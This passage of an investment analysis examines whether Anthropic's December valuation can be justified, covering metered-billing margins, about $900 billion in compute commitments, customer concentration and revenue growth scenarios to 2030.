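PitchBook acknowledged that no prospectus could test the revenue forecast for 2030, and the share price now depends on much higher revenue that year than it did in May. By PitchBook's method and at base-scenario cash margins, December's $2.2 trillion valuation requires roughly $735 to $960 billion of revenue in 2030. That is nine to twelve times October's run rate, or growth of about 80 to 95% a year. At the bull scenario's cash margins, $570 to $720 billion would be enough. PitchBook calls its method conservative because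 it assumes that fast growth ends in 2030. An investor who expects fast growth to continue can justify the price with less 2030 revenue, but even the top of PitchBook's bull valuation range, increased at 12% a year for six months, is only about $1.75 trillion.

### Why investors might like metered revenue, and why they might not

Suppose a vendor has $100 million in revenue and spends $55 million on computing, of which $15 million is for serving customers. These are the proportions in Anthropic's first-half accounts. If the vendor has committed to all of this computing in advance, it still pays the $55 million when use falls, and it has to buy another $15 million worth when use doubles.

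| Revenue left after computing | Flat-rate seats | Metered use |
|---|---|---|
| Use stays the same | $45 million | $45 million |
| Use doubles | $30 million | $130 million |
| Use falls by 30% | $45 million | $15 million |

Under usage-based billing, heavy users no longer erode the vendor's margin. This was very valuable in 2026, when use per developer was growing quickly. But a fall in use of less than a third is enough to cut the vendor's profit by two-thirds, while a flat-rate vendor loses nothing until contracts come up for renewal.

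Price cuts do similar damage. If the metered vendor lowers its prices by 20% and sells no more tokens, its gross margin falls only from 85% to 81%, but the share of revenue left after all computing costs falls from 45% to 31%. Kahn reports that Anthropic warned investors it might have to cut token prices.

OpenAI's stall in the autumn shows that growth can stop quickly. Its revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters. But according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini cites, its run rate at the end of November was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target. Landymore writes that insiders blamed the stall on customers not spending more after a poor reception for the GPT-6.2 model. The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect because OpenAI relies more on consumers, and OpenAI told Fortune that its enterprise run rate had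 doubled in the third quarter.

### Computing commitments and contracted revenue

On 2 November Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045. Earlier articles give lower totals, such as Kahn's $475 billion, partly because they leave out chip leases.

Anthropic could end up paying less or more than the $895.4 billion in commitments it disclosed. About $213.8 billion of that total depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The total also excludes an estimated $150 to $175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

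Anthropic has $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it hasn't yet recorded, up from $10.8 billion in June. Its compute commitments are about 65 times as large, but that ratio exaggerates the problem, because the commitments stretch over nearly two decades and most customers spend far more than their contracts require. A one-year comparison is more useful. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Even if Anthropic recorded all of its contracted revenue in that time, the revenue would cover only about a fifth of that amount. The minimum-spend contracts that Anthropic offers large customers should raise that share, but Anthropic gives those customers lower prices in return.

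The rest has to come from customers who are free to leave. If sales stayed at October's run rate, the $70.7 billion for computing would take 87 cents of every dollar of revenue. To keep that share at the third quarter's 58 cents, revenue over those twelve months would have to average about 50% more than in October. Some of the payments are for equipment that Anthropic will expense over several years, so reported profits may look better than this, but it still has to make the payments in cash.

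### The largest customers

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If one of average size had left before the third quarter, Anthropic would have lost about $850 million of revenue in that quarter. If computing costs had stayed the same, that loss could have removed a third of the quarter's adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion.

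These customers probably resell Claude or build it into their own products. Many businesses that do this already offer several companies' models, and they can move work between those models faster than a bank can retrain thousands of employees. They also have the most to gain from bargaining over the price per token.

### Can growth cover the commitments?

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. In its S-1 filing, the company wrote, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". It also had an operating loss in the third quarter. When Anthropic projected its first quarterly profit, it had warned investors that later quarters might not be profitable as computing commitments fell due, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

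The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the filing at length, thinks the slowdown was temporary. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames it mainly on a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's, and also mentions claims that use drops in the summer. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. He put the commitments at roughly $800 billion and thinks Anthropic "will need more".

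The $81 billion run rate, published after he wrote, gives him some support because it is 19% above the third quarter's annualized revenue. But it is at most 25% above the $65 billion reported for the end of July, so growth from summer to autumn was much slower than in the spring. And if customers left for OpenAI's models in one quarter and came back in the next, they could leave again.

Anthropic also has enough money to pay more than three years of commitments at the coming year's rate. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It raised another $107 billion in November. Anthropic also expects its margins to improve as its own long-term capacity replaces the expensive computing it now rents at short notice. Shareholders would still gain nothing if Anthropic spent the money on chips that customers don't use.

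About $451.6 billion of the commitments falls before the end of 2030, which makes it possible to check them against PitchBook's scenarios. The table assumes that revenue grows at a steady rate from October's $81 billion:

| Revenue in 2030 | Growth per year | Total revenue, October 2026 to December 2030 | Share taken by commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion (bottom of the bear scenario) | 18% | $500 billion | 91% |
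| $250 billion (bottom of the base scenario) | 35% | $695 billion | 65% |
| $345 billion (least needed for $965 billion) | 48% | $870 billion | 52% |
| $500 billion (top of the bull scenario) | 63% | $1.14 trillion | 40% |

If revenue grows about 40% a year, the commitments will stay at 58% of revenue, the same share that Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter. Its revenue grew by more than 40% in three months, so the optimists have a good case that it can pay for what it has ordered. To justify the December share price, however, revenue would have to grow about twice as fast as that 40% annual rate, every year until 2030, and any further computing needed for that growth would add to the commitments in the table.
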